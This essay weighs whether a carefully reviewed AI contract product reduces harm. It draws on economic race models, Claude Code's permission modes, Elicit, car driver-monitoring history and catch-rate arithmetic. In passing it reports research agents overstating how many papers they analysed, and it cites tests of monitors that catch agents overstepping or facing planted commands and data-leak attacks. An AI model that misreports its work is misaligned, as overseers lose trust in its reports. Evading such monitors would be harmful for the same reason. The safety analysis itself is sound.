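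Forethought doesn't think this makes such efforts pointless. The market may take a year or two to adjust. Forethought advises choosing features that the market rewards poorly and building on things that will outlast the current generation of models. Contracts in which lawyers have marked every mistake would probably stay useful longer than prompts written for one model.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents an economic model in which two firms each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it first. The product may be unsafe, and the firm pays for only part of any damage. A firm that releases first gets a larger share of the later market, for example because customers find it a nuisance to switch.

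As a simplified example, suppose two firms will share a market worth $10 million next year, with $5 million going to each if neither releases early. Releasing early costs a firm $1 million in expected claims, but a firm that releases before the other takes $2 million of the other's share.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | $5 million | $3 million |
| **Firm releases early** | $6 million | $4 million |

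The table shows what the firm earns. Each firm does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both release early and earn $4 million each instead of the $5 million each would earn if both waited. If going first gained a firm only $500,000, both would wait.

Choi and colleagues find that such a race is more likely when the two products share the same risks. A firm whose own product turns out to be safe can then expect its rival's to be safe too, so it has more to gain from getting ahead. Two contract tools that run on the same frontier model would share risks in this way. But a firm may also hold back and let its rival take the risk of finding out whether the technology is safe. The maker of the agent might wait to see whether another company's unread contracts end up in court.

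A review step can help a company reach the market first. If lawyers catch enough of the AI's mistakes, the company can sell the assistant before the agent is safe enough to work alone. Once the model improves, the company no longer needs the lawyers for that purpose and will face the same pressure as its competitors to remove them.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers firms racing to build AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and puts a larger share into speed when more firms are in the race. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good. As the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) explains, a firm would suffer in a catastrophe whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to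 win.

A founder who enters a market to make it safer is one more competitor, and in this model that pushes the others towards speed. But in the same model, if one firm can credibly commit to more caution, its rivals slow down too, and the whole race becomes safer.

Much of this may not apply to contract software, because the firms in the model all face the same catastrophe, while a botched contract mainly hurts one seller and its customers. If the company promises to go slowly, its rival may advertise that it is faster. A commitment also has to be hard to reverse. Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code with an update, and a contract company could do the same just as easily. Its commitment would be more believable if it promised customers in writing that it would send no contract without a lawyer's approval, and agreed to pay them whenever it did.

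### Where people still check

Claude Code has kept some human approvals even for users who choose to bypass permission checks. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent still asks these users before using a tool that their organisation has marked as needing permission. It also asks before certain dangerous deletions, though they can turn that prompt off.

Changes listed in the product's change log (Anthropic, 2026) suggest that a prompt may be added to let the agent do more, and removed if it holds up unattended work. In October 2026 Anthropic added a card in Slack, the workplace chat service, on which a user can allow or refuse an action that Claude would previously have refused by itself. The user lost nothing by this extra step, because it let the agent do more. On 3 November Anthropic added a prompt that appeared before the agent sent the user's email address over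 the network. On 9 November it replaced that prompt with a narrower automatic refusal, so that scheduled jobs would no longer stop and wait for an answer when nobody was there to give one.

Large organisations can keep human review longer because an administrator decides for everyone. Anthropic at first left auto mode optional on its Enterprise plan to give administrators time to consider it, and administrators can still require a different mode or turn auto mode off. OpenAI (2026) likewise says security teams need to control when a person must approve an action. But administrators can also remove review for everyone at once. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

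Elicit, the research assistant that grew out of Ought, is a useful test because its founders believed in supervising an AI's process before agents were common. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun say they began rebuilding the product around research agents in spring 2025. To keep the process checkable, they designed a small programming language in which the agent writes its plan. Elicit's software then carries out the same steps on every document, whether there are ten or ten thousand.

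Stuhlmüller illustrates why this matters with a small test. He asked several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had actually analysed, and they usually replied with an apology. This is an anecdote from an interested party, since he was comparing competitors with his own product, but anyone with the papers could repeat the test.

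Elicit kept its step-by-step design but did not keep a person at every step. Byun says reading everything a model did, in order, is an inefficient way to check it, and she prefers tests such as changing an assumption to see whether the conclusion changes. Elicit's engineers have also automated much of their own work. Their system produces 30 to 50 code changes a week, and they hope it will keep running without them over the year-end holiday.

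Elicit's customers help explain why the design lasted. Elicit works with seven of the 20 largest life-science companies, and some of their staff have to defend a drug's price to regulators and insurers. A scientist in that position needs to show where each claim came from, even if she would be happy with a quick summary herself. Law firms resemble these customers in that they answer to clients and courts for what they send out.

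### How long the difference lasts

The first question is how much it costs to catch a mistake. Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and she spends 20 minutes reviewing each of 1,000 contracts. The review then costs $100,000. The table shows how the cost per caught mistake changes with the number of mistakes that reach her, if she always catches a third of them. All figures are invented.

| | Minutes per contract | Mistakes reaching her | Mistakes she catches | Cost of each |
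|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 20 | 30 | 10 | $10,000 |
| An automated check catches half first | 20 | 15 | 5 | $20,000 |
| A better model makes a tenth as many mistakes | 20 | 3 | 1 | $100,000 |
| The same better model, with a shorter check | 5 | 3 | 1 | $25,000 |

If an undetected mistake costs a firm $50,000 on average, the review pays for itself in every row except the third. As models improve, an unchanged review step will eventually cost more than it saves, even if the lawyer is as careful as ever. The company can delay this by making the review shorter. If most of the loss from a mistake falls on the other party to the contract, the firm may drop the review even while it still saves everyone combined more than it costs.

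Whether the review survives also depends on how easily someone can remove it. A lawyer can turn it off in a second if it is a personal setting, but not if her firm's insurer requires it. Switching costs help the company for a time, because a firm that has trained its staff on the assistant will put up with some inconvenience before moving to the agent. They also protect the agent at firms that installed it first.

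A legal requirement would preserve human review, but the two products would no longer differ in whether they include it. If the law required a lawyer to read every contract edited by AI, the rival would have to add that step to its agent, and customers would get the review whether or not the company existed.

The founder's argument depends on the customers who are less likely to keep the review. All 300 of the prevented mistakes are at the 30 law firms that would have accepted either product, so little stops those firms from switching the review off or moving to the agent. The other 20 firms would never have bought the agent and will probably keep the review for years, but without the assistant their lawyers would have read every contract anyway.

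## How one product can change how others are built and used

The assistant prevents mistakes only at the law firms that use it, and the firms that gain most from it are the most likely to stop using it. Premise 5, that products shape usage norms beyond their own customers, suggests how the assistant could still help despite both limits. A product has a spillover when it changes how people build or use other products. If the rival adds a good review step because the assistant sold well, the rival's customers benefit too, and they may keep benefiting after the assistant is gone.

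### What makes a practice a norm

Suppose most lawyers in a city read AI-edited contracts before sending them out. Each lawyer might have her own reasons, so the shared habit alone doesn't make reading a norm. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, argues that people follow a social norm because of what they believe about each other. On her account, reading is a usage norm among these lawyers if enough of them prefer to read as long as they believe that most of the others read and that most of the others think a lawyer should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation.

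One way to tell a norm from its neighbours is to ask what would make the lawyer stop.

| Why she reads the contract | What this is | What would make her stop |
|---|---|---|
| She has always read contracts | A habit | Something that breaks her routine |
| The software holds the contract until she opens it | A default | A change to the setting |
| Her firm's insurer requires it | A rule | The end of the requirement, or of its enforcement |
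| She thinks other lawyers read theirs and would think less of her if she didn't | A usage norm | Learning that other lawyers have stopped, or no longer mind |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives brushing teeth as an example of a shared habit, because people would do it whatever other people did. Rules have a known author and formal penalties, while people usually enforce norms through gossip and damage to reputation. Bicchieri also treats moral norms as a separate category. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying dues, but "everybody else did it" doesn't excuse killing prisoners. A lawyer who thinks sending out an unread contract is morally wrong would keep reading contracts even if no other lawyer did.

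These differences matter for premise 5 because a company controls its defaults but not what people expect of each other. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, many users' behaviour could change the same day, regardless of what they thought a careful programmer should do. Nobody can change a norm by changing a setting, although norms can also change quickly, as they did for smoking in public.

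People can also be wrong about what others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a survey in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A law firm could have the opposite problem, with every lawyer skimming the AI's edits while believing that her colleagues read theirs carefully. If the lawyers learned that everyone skims, the norm of careful review could end very quickly. Anthropic's disclosure that Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts may have had this effect on some programmers. A product can also support a norm by making review visible. If each redline showed the name of the lawyer who checked it, the other side would learn that somebody had reviewed it and might start to expect such review from every firm.

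### How much a default does

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons covering 73,675 participants. In each comparison, some people got an option unless they declined it, and others got it only if they asked. Making the option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect. In the 38 comparisons where people made a yes-or-no choice, it raised uptake by an average of about 27 percentage points.

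Of the 58 studies, 46 found a clear positive effect, ten found no clear effect, and two found that the default backfired. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. A lawyer who finds approval switched on may conclude that the software's makers think she ought to check, which is close to a normative expectation.

These figures may be too high because of publication bias, which arises when studies with striking results get into journals and the rest don't. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for this bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, but they warned that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) examined a larger collection of studies on nudges, which are changes in how people see their options. After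 they corrected for publication bias, the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For the category that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. They call the evidence in that category undecided.

Trials outside universities point to the same conclusion. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) discusses DellaVigna and Linos's comparison of published academic studies with the complete records of 126 trials by two large American nudge units. The average nudge changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points in the units' trials, against 8.7 in academic journals. These averages mix many kinds of nudge, and Dung accepts that some may have large effects even if most don't.

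Suppose the rival copies the assistant's approval step, and 40 law firms use the agent. If switching the step on by default raises its uptake by 27 percentage points, about 11 more firms will use it. If the effect is 1.4 points, the expected gain is about half a firm. Automatic enrolment makes employees 50% more likely to join a retirement plan, but they can then forget about the plan, whereas the approval step takes a lawyer's time on every contract. She has a new reason to switch it off each day, so even the gain of 11 firms may not last.

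### Users, rivals, buyers and regulators

A product could affect norms through its users. A lawyer who has spent two years with the assistant might join a firm that uses the agent and switch on its approval option. Her habit would become part of a norm if her new colleagues noticed it and came to expect it of each other. To show this, a researcher could follow lawyers who change firms and compare those who had used the assistant with those who hadn't, preferably where the first firm had assigned its software at random.

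The survey of programmers by Wu and colleagues is consistent with this, since the autonomy people gave their agents depended far more on the person than on the task. But some people may be cautious by temperament. Users can also carry bad habits. According to Green Car Reports, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk said after a series of Autopilot crashes that they usually seemed to involve experienced drivers who had become complacent.

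Rivals may copy a feature because it wins customers. This would spread careful design even if no one cared about safety. But similar features, such as the automated checks in Claude Code and Codex, don't prove copying. Better evidence would be a rival that loses sales, adds the feature soon afterwards and reproduces details it didn't need, such as the same five categories of doubtful clause.

Buyers can spread a feature by requiring it in their contracts. A bank's legal department might notice the assistant's record of who approved each edit and require such a record from every outside law firm it hires. The rival would have to provide one or lose those firms as customers, even though the bank never bought the assistant. Dated purchasing terms whose wording follows the product's would be good evidence of this. However, requiring an approval in a contract is much easier than requiring the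 approver to catch problems, so this route may mostly spread review in name only.

Regulators and standards bodies can use a product as proof that something is feasible. Requiring a safeguard is hard while every manufacturer says it can't be built, but easier once one of them sells it. Evidence of this effect would be an official document that cites the product or uses it as a standard for others.

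### Elicit as an existence proof

Ought hoped others would copy its approach with Elicit, as it explained on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022. A reader had asked why it was building Elicit when it could work directly on making AI do what people intend. Ought replied that researchers already knew many approaches to avoid but lacked "safety attractors", approaches that are both safer than the usual ones and able to compete with them. It wanted Elicit to be an "existence proof" that there is a better way to do certain complex tasks, so that others would adopt the approach out of self-interest, whether or not they cared that it was safer.

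Elicit's approach was to break a question into parts small enough to check. To find out whether a medical study was double-blind, for instance, it might determine separately whether the patients and the researchers knew who was getting the treatment. For the patients, it might find the paragraphs that mention a placebo and check whether each one shows that the study used one. A person can check the answer for each paragraph in seconds.

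Rivals will copy this design out of self-interest only if it gives customers something they will pay for. Ought said that a bigger model could be the best solution to some product problems, and that it sometimes worried about breaking questions into parts where this didn't help. At the time, it had ten staff and about 10,000 people using Elicit each month. That usage is good evidence that researchers wanted an AI assistant, but weaker evidence that they wanted one built this way.

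There is little sign that anyone copied Ought's method. Asked whether others were still studying it, Ought was unsure at first, then named interested researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind. It also mentioned one research technique built on a similar idea. None of these was a competing product, and the researchers may well have been interested for their own reasons. Four years later, Andreas Stuhlmüller ran a small test of rival research agents. If it is representative, the rivals hadn't adopted the part of the design that mattered most to Ought, a process people could check.

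Many AI products now show a plan or a list of steps, and some of their designers may have used Elicit. But a list of steps is much easier to copy than a system whose parts someone can check separately.

Elicit may yet have more influence through its buyers. If its customers at drug companies start to demand that every supplier show the source of each claim, rivals will have to do the same. So far Elicit has shown that a company can sell such a product, but not that competitors will follow.

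### Eyes on the road or hands on the wheel

Cars have a longer record than AI products. For about a decade, several carmakers have sold partial driving automation, in which the car steers, brakes and keeps its distance. Much like the lawyer, the driver watches a system that is usually right and has to step in when it is wrong.

In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's partial automation, hit a truck crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's owner. Fortune (2017) reported that his hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during 37 minutes of the trip. He touched it for one to three seconds at a time after the car warned him. These touches were a clear case of nominal review, because they answered the warnings without showing that he was watching the road.

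General Motors (GM) designed Super Cruise to watch the driver. The system used a small camera and infrared lights to track the driver's head position and work out where the driver was looking. GM had planned to launch it in late 2016 but said it wasn't ready. Chief engineer Barry Walkup said the company had added the attention function "to insist on driver supervision". In GM's *Cadillac Embarks On Its First-Ever Hands-Free Drive With Super Cruise* (2017), the president of Cadillac said the brand was "setting new industry standards".

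In September 2017, shortly before Super Cruise went on sale, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its recommendations on the Florida crash. The NTSB, which investigates accidents but can't order companies to change anything, asked six carmakers to monitor drivers better. *Auto-makers told their autopilots need better safeguards* (The Register, 2017) lists them as Tesla, Audi, BMW, Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo. Five replied within the 90 days allowed. Four years later, the NTSB was still complaining that Tesla hadn't replied, according to TechYes (2021).

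In May 2018 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Tesla had considered and rejected tracking drivers' eyes and adding more steering-wheel sensors, partly because of cost. Musk replied that Tesla had rejected eye tracking because it was ineffective, according to Engadget's *Tesla reportedly nixed Autopilot safeguards for cost and ineffectiveness* (2018). Executives also thought the equipment would annoy drivers, according to Tesla Motors Club (2018). Tesla said it had explored many technologies and chosen a sensor that detects hands turning the wheel, combined with visual and audible alerts.

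Another Tesla driver had died that March in Mountain View, California. The NTSB blamed the limits of Autopilot, the driver's overreliance on it, and his distraction, probably by a game on his phone, as ISHN reported. The NTSB also criticised the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver. In 2020 it asked for a performance standard for driver monitoring systems and a legal requirement to install them (NTSB, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, replied that it was continuing its research and that committees of engineers were looking at the subject (NHTSA, 2020), but it did not commit to either measure.

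In 2021 Tesla began using in-car cameras to monitor drivers' attention. That August NHTSA opened an investigation into 11 crashes in which Teslas had hit or come into conflict with emergency vehicles at the roadside. The agency soon found that hands on the wheel were a poor sign of attention. In 11 crashes for which it had data, drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last seconds, according to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*.

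NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in its investigation and set aside about half as irrelevant or impossible to assess. In 211 of the others, which killed 14 people, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to (NHTSA, 2024). The driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to measure this. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) adds that the drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged.

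Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings and controls through a software update. NHTSA opened a second inquiry four months later into whether the update was adequate, because of further crashes. Owners also had to opt in to part of the update, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

In parallel, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, announced that it would rate the safeguards in these systems, and that a good rating would require checks on both the driver's eyes and hands (IIHS, 2022). In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), it rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Super Cruise was one of the marginal ones.

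### Did the stricter product cause the change?

More than six years after GM's Super Cruise went on sale, none of the 14 systems met all of IIHS's monitoring requirements, though Ford's came close. The Mercedes system had no camera for watching the driver. If rivals had copied GM because its camera sold cars, we would expect good monitoring to have spread through the industry within a few years.

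The timing also suggests that crashes mattered more. The NTSB asked for better monitoring because of the Florida crash, before any customer had bought Super Cruise. Tesla's recall followed an investigation that began with crashes. Fortune (2024) reported that carmakers started preparing changes after the IIHS tests, but they were responding to a bad rating and not obviously to a competitor.

GM's product probably helped less directly, by showing what a carmaker could do. Consumer Reports, which tests products for buyers, contrasted Super Cruise with the systems it criticised from Tesla and others, and said GM's camera had monitored drivers well. NHTSA sent questions to Tesla's competitors, compared their systems on the road and concluded that Tesla was an "industry outlier" in combining weak checks on the driver with a very permissive system. Without stricter products for comparison, NHTSA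 could still have counted the crashes, but it would have found it harder to call Tesla's design unusual. IIHS similarly concluded that fixes were readily available, because at least one system did well in each category of its tests.

This is good evidence for the regulatory route, but GM doesn't deserve all the credit. NHTSA compared Tesla with its competitors as a group, and Subaru also fitted cameras that track the driver's head and eyes, according to Transport Topics' *Driver Engagement Critical Issue for Cars That Steer Themselves*. If GM had never built Super Cruise, investigators would probably still have had a stricter system to compare with Tesla's, perhaps a year or two later. A single product's contribution is then to bring the change about sooner, as with any feature a rival would eventually have supplied.

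The case suggests that a careful product may have little influence until something goes wrong. The assistant could spend years as a minor product that competitors ignore, then become important when a court or an insurer asks whether an unread contract could have been avoided. It must still be on sale by then, or at least well documented. If the founder takes credit for the reform, they should also acknowledge that it came only after people were harmed.

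### How a careful product can prepare the way for careless ones

GM put the camera in its cars to make hands-free driving acceptable, a more ambitious feature than Tesla offered, since Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Consumer Reports noted that an early GM announcement said drivers would be able to "safely complete common tasks" such as taking a phone call. By 2024 Ford and Nissan also sold hands-free systems. Ford's alerted drivers at once if they covered the camera, but failed to detect when their hands were busy with something else.

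Super Cruise was not strict in every respect, since it was one of only two systems in the IIHS tests that would change lanes without driver input. A competitor that copied GM could adopt the hands-free driving, the unprompted lane changes or the camera, and customers would notice the camera least.

The same could happen with contracts. Before the assistant, a cautious partner might have refused to let software edit a contract. After two years of good results, she and her clients are used to it and have learned that AI can edit contracts. They may forget that it went well partly because a lawyer read every change, or remember but decide that the lawyer no longer finds much. Either way, the agent is easier to sell to her than it would have been two years earlier.

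Bicchieri's distinction helps explain why delegation could spread faster than review. Other law firms can see that a respected firm uses AI for its contracts, so their empirical expectations change, but they can't see the 20 minutes a lawyer spends checking each one. Unless the firm shows its checks, competitors will learn that using AI is normal without learning that the firm relies on a lawyer's review.

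The effect could cancel the direct benefit. In the earlier example, 20 law firms bought the assistant but would never have bought the agent. Suppose their lawyers made 15 serious mistakes per thousand contracts without AI, while the agent makes 30. If all 20 firms became comfortable with AI and switched to the agent, they would make 300 more mistakes a year than if the company had never existed. That is as many as the assistant prevents at the 30 firms it takes from the rival. If only five switched, they would make 75 more.

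Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI products, and the opposite could happen. People who have used a careful product may notice what a careless one lacks, as Consumer Reports did after testing Super Cruise. A founder could check for the effect by asking departing customers what they switched to and whether they would have considered it before using the assistant. She could also reduce the effect by making the review hard to overlook. A monthly report of the mistakes her customers' lawyers had caught would be a reminder of why the review is needed.

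What a careful product replaces also matters. IIHS says there is little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. If that is right, even a well-monitored system may be no safer than an attentive person driving without it, and making such systems respectable has a downside that a comparison with Tesla would not show.

### Norms that somebody writes down

Companies and governments have begun to put expectations about human control in writing. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes a draft code that Microsoft published in September 2026 for its own AI models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and task completion. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide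 development from 2027.

The code is a rule for the models, and it could contribute to a norm among builders if other companies come to expect such commitments of each other. Microsoft also sells legal software, so its choices could reach far more law firms than a start-up's would. But control in this sense doesn't require review, so a model can accept shutdown at any moment and still send out a thousand contracts that nobody has read. The code would help most at a law firm that has already decided a lawyer must approve each contract, because a model that followed it would wait for approval instead of working around it.

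The European Union's AI Act goes further for the uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are closer to effective review than most company policies because they address the risk that a person assigned to check the system won't actually do so.

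These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Reviewing contracts for private clients doesn't appear to be on the high-risk list. The Act would therefore probably affect the assistant and the agent only indirectly, for example if a cautious bank copied the Act's wording into its purchasing terms.

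The Act is also poor evidence that products create norms, because the European Commission included human oversight in its first proposal in April 2021, before today's contract tools and coding agents existed. A product could still influence what the duty means in practice, since somebody has to decide what counts as effective oversight. The delay leaves more time to collect examples.

IIHS could ask for an alert within ten seconds because a tester can sit in the car and time it. In a comparable test of contract software, a tester would hide known mistakes among the AI's edits and count how many the lawyers catch. If a company ran this test and published the results, including the bad ones, a standards body could use it as a starting point. Without such a test, a standard will probably require only an approval button, which the agent's maker could add quickly.

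## Comparing revenue and design in one calculation

The example of the hundred law firms needed a new calculation every time a premise changed. A single formula can cover premises 1 to 3, and premises 4 and 5 need only a little more arithmetic. The numbers are invented, except for a few catch rates and costs that come from named sources.

### The formula

It has five quantities:

- *N*, the number of tasks customers give the company's product in a year
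- *h*, the number of harmful actions the AI proposes per task
- *d*, the diversion share
- *c<sub>own</sub>*, the catch rate of the company's product
- *c<sub>rival</sub>*, the catch rate of the rival's product

Assume that the AI proposes harmful actions equally often in both products, and that the tasks new to AI carried no AI risk before.

With the company in the market, the AI in its product proposes *N* × *h* harmful actions, and a fraction 1 − *c<sub>own</sub>* of them take effect. If the company had stayed out, the rival would have handled *d* × *N* of the tasks and let through a fraction 1 − *c<sub>rival</sub>* of the harmful actions. The difference is the yearly change in harmful actions that take effect:

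*N* × *h* × [(1 − *c<sub>own</sub>*) − *d*(1 − *c<sub>rival</sub>*)].

Separating the new tasks from the diverted ones turns this into

*N* × *h* × [(1 − *d*)(1 − *c<sub>own</sub>*) − *d*(*c<sub>own</sub>* − *c<sub>rival</sub>*)].

The first term in the square brackets is the harm that comes with new use, and the second is the harm avoided on tasks taken from the rival. A negative total means that entry reduces harm. If the company has the higher catch rate, this happens only when

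*d* > (1 − *c<sub>own</sub>*) / (1 − *c<sub>rival</sub>*).

The fraction on the right compares how much harm the two products let through per task. If the company's product lets through half as much as the rival's, more than half of its use must come from the rival.

Suppose customers give the product 1,000,000 tasks a year and *h* is 0.001, so the AI proposes 1,000 harmful actions. The diversion share *d* is 0.9, the company catches 50% of harmful actions, and the rival catches 10%. New use adds 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50 uncaught harmful actions, while the diverted tasks avoid 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 360. The product therefore reduces uncaught harmful actions by 310 a year. The break-even *d* is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

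The law firms' assistant handles 50,000 contracts with 30 mistakes per thousand and catches a third of the mistakes. It takes 60% of its work from an agent that catches none, which is less than the 67% it needs to break even, so by the formula its entry adds 100 mistakes a year. The earlier calculation gave 200 fewer mistakes a year because it also counted the 300 that lawyers at the 20 new firms used to make themselves. Leaving out people's own mistakes makes the company's entry look worse than it is, unless nobody was doing the new tasks before.

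Tobacco researchers face the same problem when a less harmful product attracts both smokers and people who have never smoked. *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers*, which argues in favor of such products, calculates that (1 − *x*)/*x* new users would cancel the benefit of one smoker who switches, where *x* is the product's risk as a share of the risk from smoking. This is the same break-even point in another form. A product with 1% of the risk could attract 99 new users per switcher before it did net harm. For snus, a smokeless tobacco, *The greater use of flavoured snus among ever-smokers versus never-smokers in Norway* cites an estimate of 14 to 25 new users per switcher. The company that catches 50% against its rival's 10% has an *x* of 0.56, so it breaks even at 0.8 new tasks for each one it diverts.

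People also move between products over time, which the formula ignores. Vugrin, Rostron and colleagues (2015) simulated a hypothetical lower-risk tobacco product in *Modeling the Potential Effects of New Tobacco Products and Policies* and found that growing numbers of new users could offset the health gains from smokers switching to it. In their main scenarios, 5% of the product's users moved on to cigarettes each year. The equivalent here is a customer who first tries AI with the careful product and later buys the rival's.

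### Trying measured catch rates

The 50% and 10% were chosen for convenience. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, human testers caught 13.6% of them and an automated check caught 89%. The table keeps *d* at 0.9 and the number of harmful proposals at 1,000.

| Company's catch rate | Rival's catch rate | Yearly change in harmful actions | Break-even *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 310 fewer | 0.56 |
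| 0.136 | 0.1 | 54 more | 0.96 |
| 0.67 | 0.89 | 231 more | None |
| 0.136 | 0.89 | 765 more | None |

If the company relies on ordinary permission prompts and the rival uses a good automated check, entry leads to 765 more harmful actions a year. Entry increases harm at any diversion share, because every task the company wins from the rival becomes less safe. In the second row, the company is more careful than its rival, but not by enough to offset the harm from new use.

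The catch rate of 0.67 comes from scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a blog post about an online game with 40,000 plays. People playing the game presumably expect threats, so 0.67 may be close to the highest rate a prompt can achieve. To reduce harm against a rival at 89%, the company would need to catch just over 90% of threats.

The rival's rate also depends on the test. An early version of Anthropic's check caught 83% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped and about 94% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Using those figures in the last row gives 711 and 813 more harmful actions instead of 765, so the choice of test hardly matters there, though it could easily matter in a closer comparison.

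A founder should be more skeptical of the estimate for her own product than of the one for the rival's. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising spending, requires analysts to correct for optimism by lowering expected benefits and raising expected costs. In this example, each percentage point off the company's catch rate means ten more harmful actions a year, whatever the diversion share. If she expects a 50% catch rate and gets 40%, the reduction in harmful actions falls from 310 to 210. If she raises her catch rate, she also can't assume that *d* stays at 0.9, because products that differ more tend to share fewer customers.

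### Adding duration and spillover

If the gap between 50% and 10% lasts five years, the company prevents 1,550 harmful actions. HM Treasury's standard discount rate of 3.5% a year would reduce this to about 1,450, so over such a short period discounting matters far less than whether the gap lasts.

Suppose the gap closes after one year because the rival would have reached 50% by then anyway. The company reduces harmful actions by 310 in the first year, but its new customers' use adds 50 in each of the next four, so the five-year reduction is only 310 − 4 × 50 = 110. If the gap closes instead because the company drops its own review and falls to 10%, new use adds 90 a year, and the five-year total is 50 more harmful actions than if the company had never existed.

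The founder can still count the 310 a year if the rival reached 50% only by copying her company, because the rival would have stayed at 10% without her.

Catch rates can also change while the basic design stays the same. Anthropic and Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's automated check with artificial attacks in a two-week pilot. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%. In the example, if the rival's catch rate rose by five percentage points, the company's 310 prevented actions would fall by 45.

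To include spillover, suppose the rest of the market handles 20,000,000 tasks a year and the AI proposes harmful actions there at the same rate, for a total of 20,000 harmful proposals. If the company's example raises the market's catch rate by one percentage point, other products stop 200 more of them, and the yearly reduction grows from 310 to 510. If the company instead makes unreviewed AI seem respectable and the market's catch rate falls by one point, the reduction shrinks to 110.

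The next table gives five-year totals, assuming that any spillover starts at once and lasts all five years.

| | Market catch rate falls 1 point | No spillover | Market catch rate rises 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap lasts five years | 550 fewer | 1,550 fewer | 2,550 fewer |
| Rival would have caught up after one year | 890 more | 110 fewer | 1,110 fewer |
| Company drops its review after one year | 1,050 more | 50 more | 950 fewer |

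A fall of 1.55 points across the market would cancel the yearly benefit, and the founder probably wouldn't notice a change that small. Negative spillover can also come from extra use. If the company's success leads other businesses to give AI 200,000 more tasks, which is 1% of the market, and their products catch 10% of harmful actions, another 180 harmful actions take effect each year. So spillover could matter more than anything the founder can measure in her own product, and she may not know whether it helps or hurts.

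### Putting the money beside it

Suppose the product has $20 million in annual sales and prices are the same with or without the company. If *d* is 0.9, the rival would have earned $18 million of that, and the other $2 million is new. If both companies pay the model's developer 30%, the developer receives an extra $600,000 a year.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $600,000 would cover about eight minutes. But 310 harmful actions would also be tiny compared with the total for all AI products, so a founder who dismisses the money because it is relatively small should dismiss her benefit too.

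The founder is now weighing 310 fewer harmful actions against $600,000 for the developer. To subtract one from the other, she would need to know how much an extra dollar speeds up AI development, how much that raises the risk of disaster, and how bad a disaster would be compared with, say, a deleted database. People who have thought about all three questions disagree enormously about the answers.

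Some users have chosen their own rate for offsetting subscription payments with donations. *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* describes a decision to give $480 to two organisations working on AI risk to offset $480 of payments. In a discussion under *Jacob Watts's Quick takes*, a commenter suggested that $10 a year would more than offset a $20-a-month subscription, which is one dollar for every 24. When asked to justify the ratio, the commenter admitted they hadn't really thought about it. At these two rates, offsetting the developer's extra $600,000 would take donations of $600,000 or $25,000 a year. Neither rate converts money into a number of harmful actions.

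Governments often have to make decisions without being able to price every cost and benefit. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) discusses an American rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. On most reasonable assumptions, the rule's costs were at least $200 million higher than the benefits officials could price. They adopted it partly because of benefits they couldn't price, such as sparing parents the lifelong anguish of killing their own child while reversing. Sunstein recommends asking how large the unpriced benefits would have to be to justify the rule's cost.

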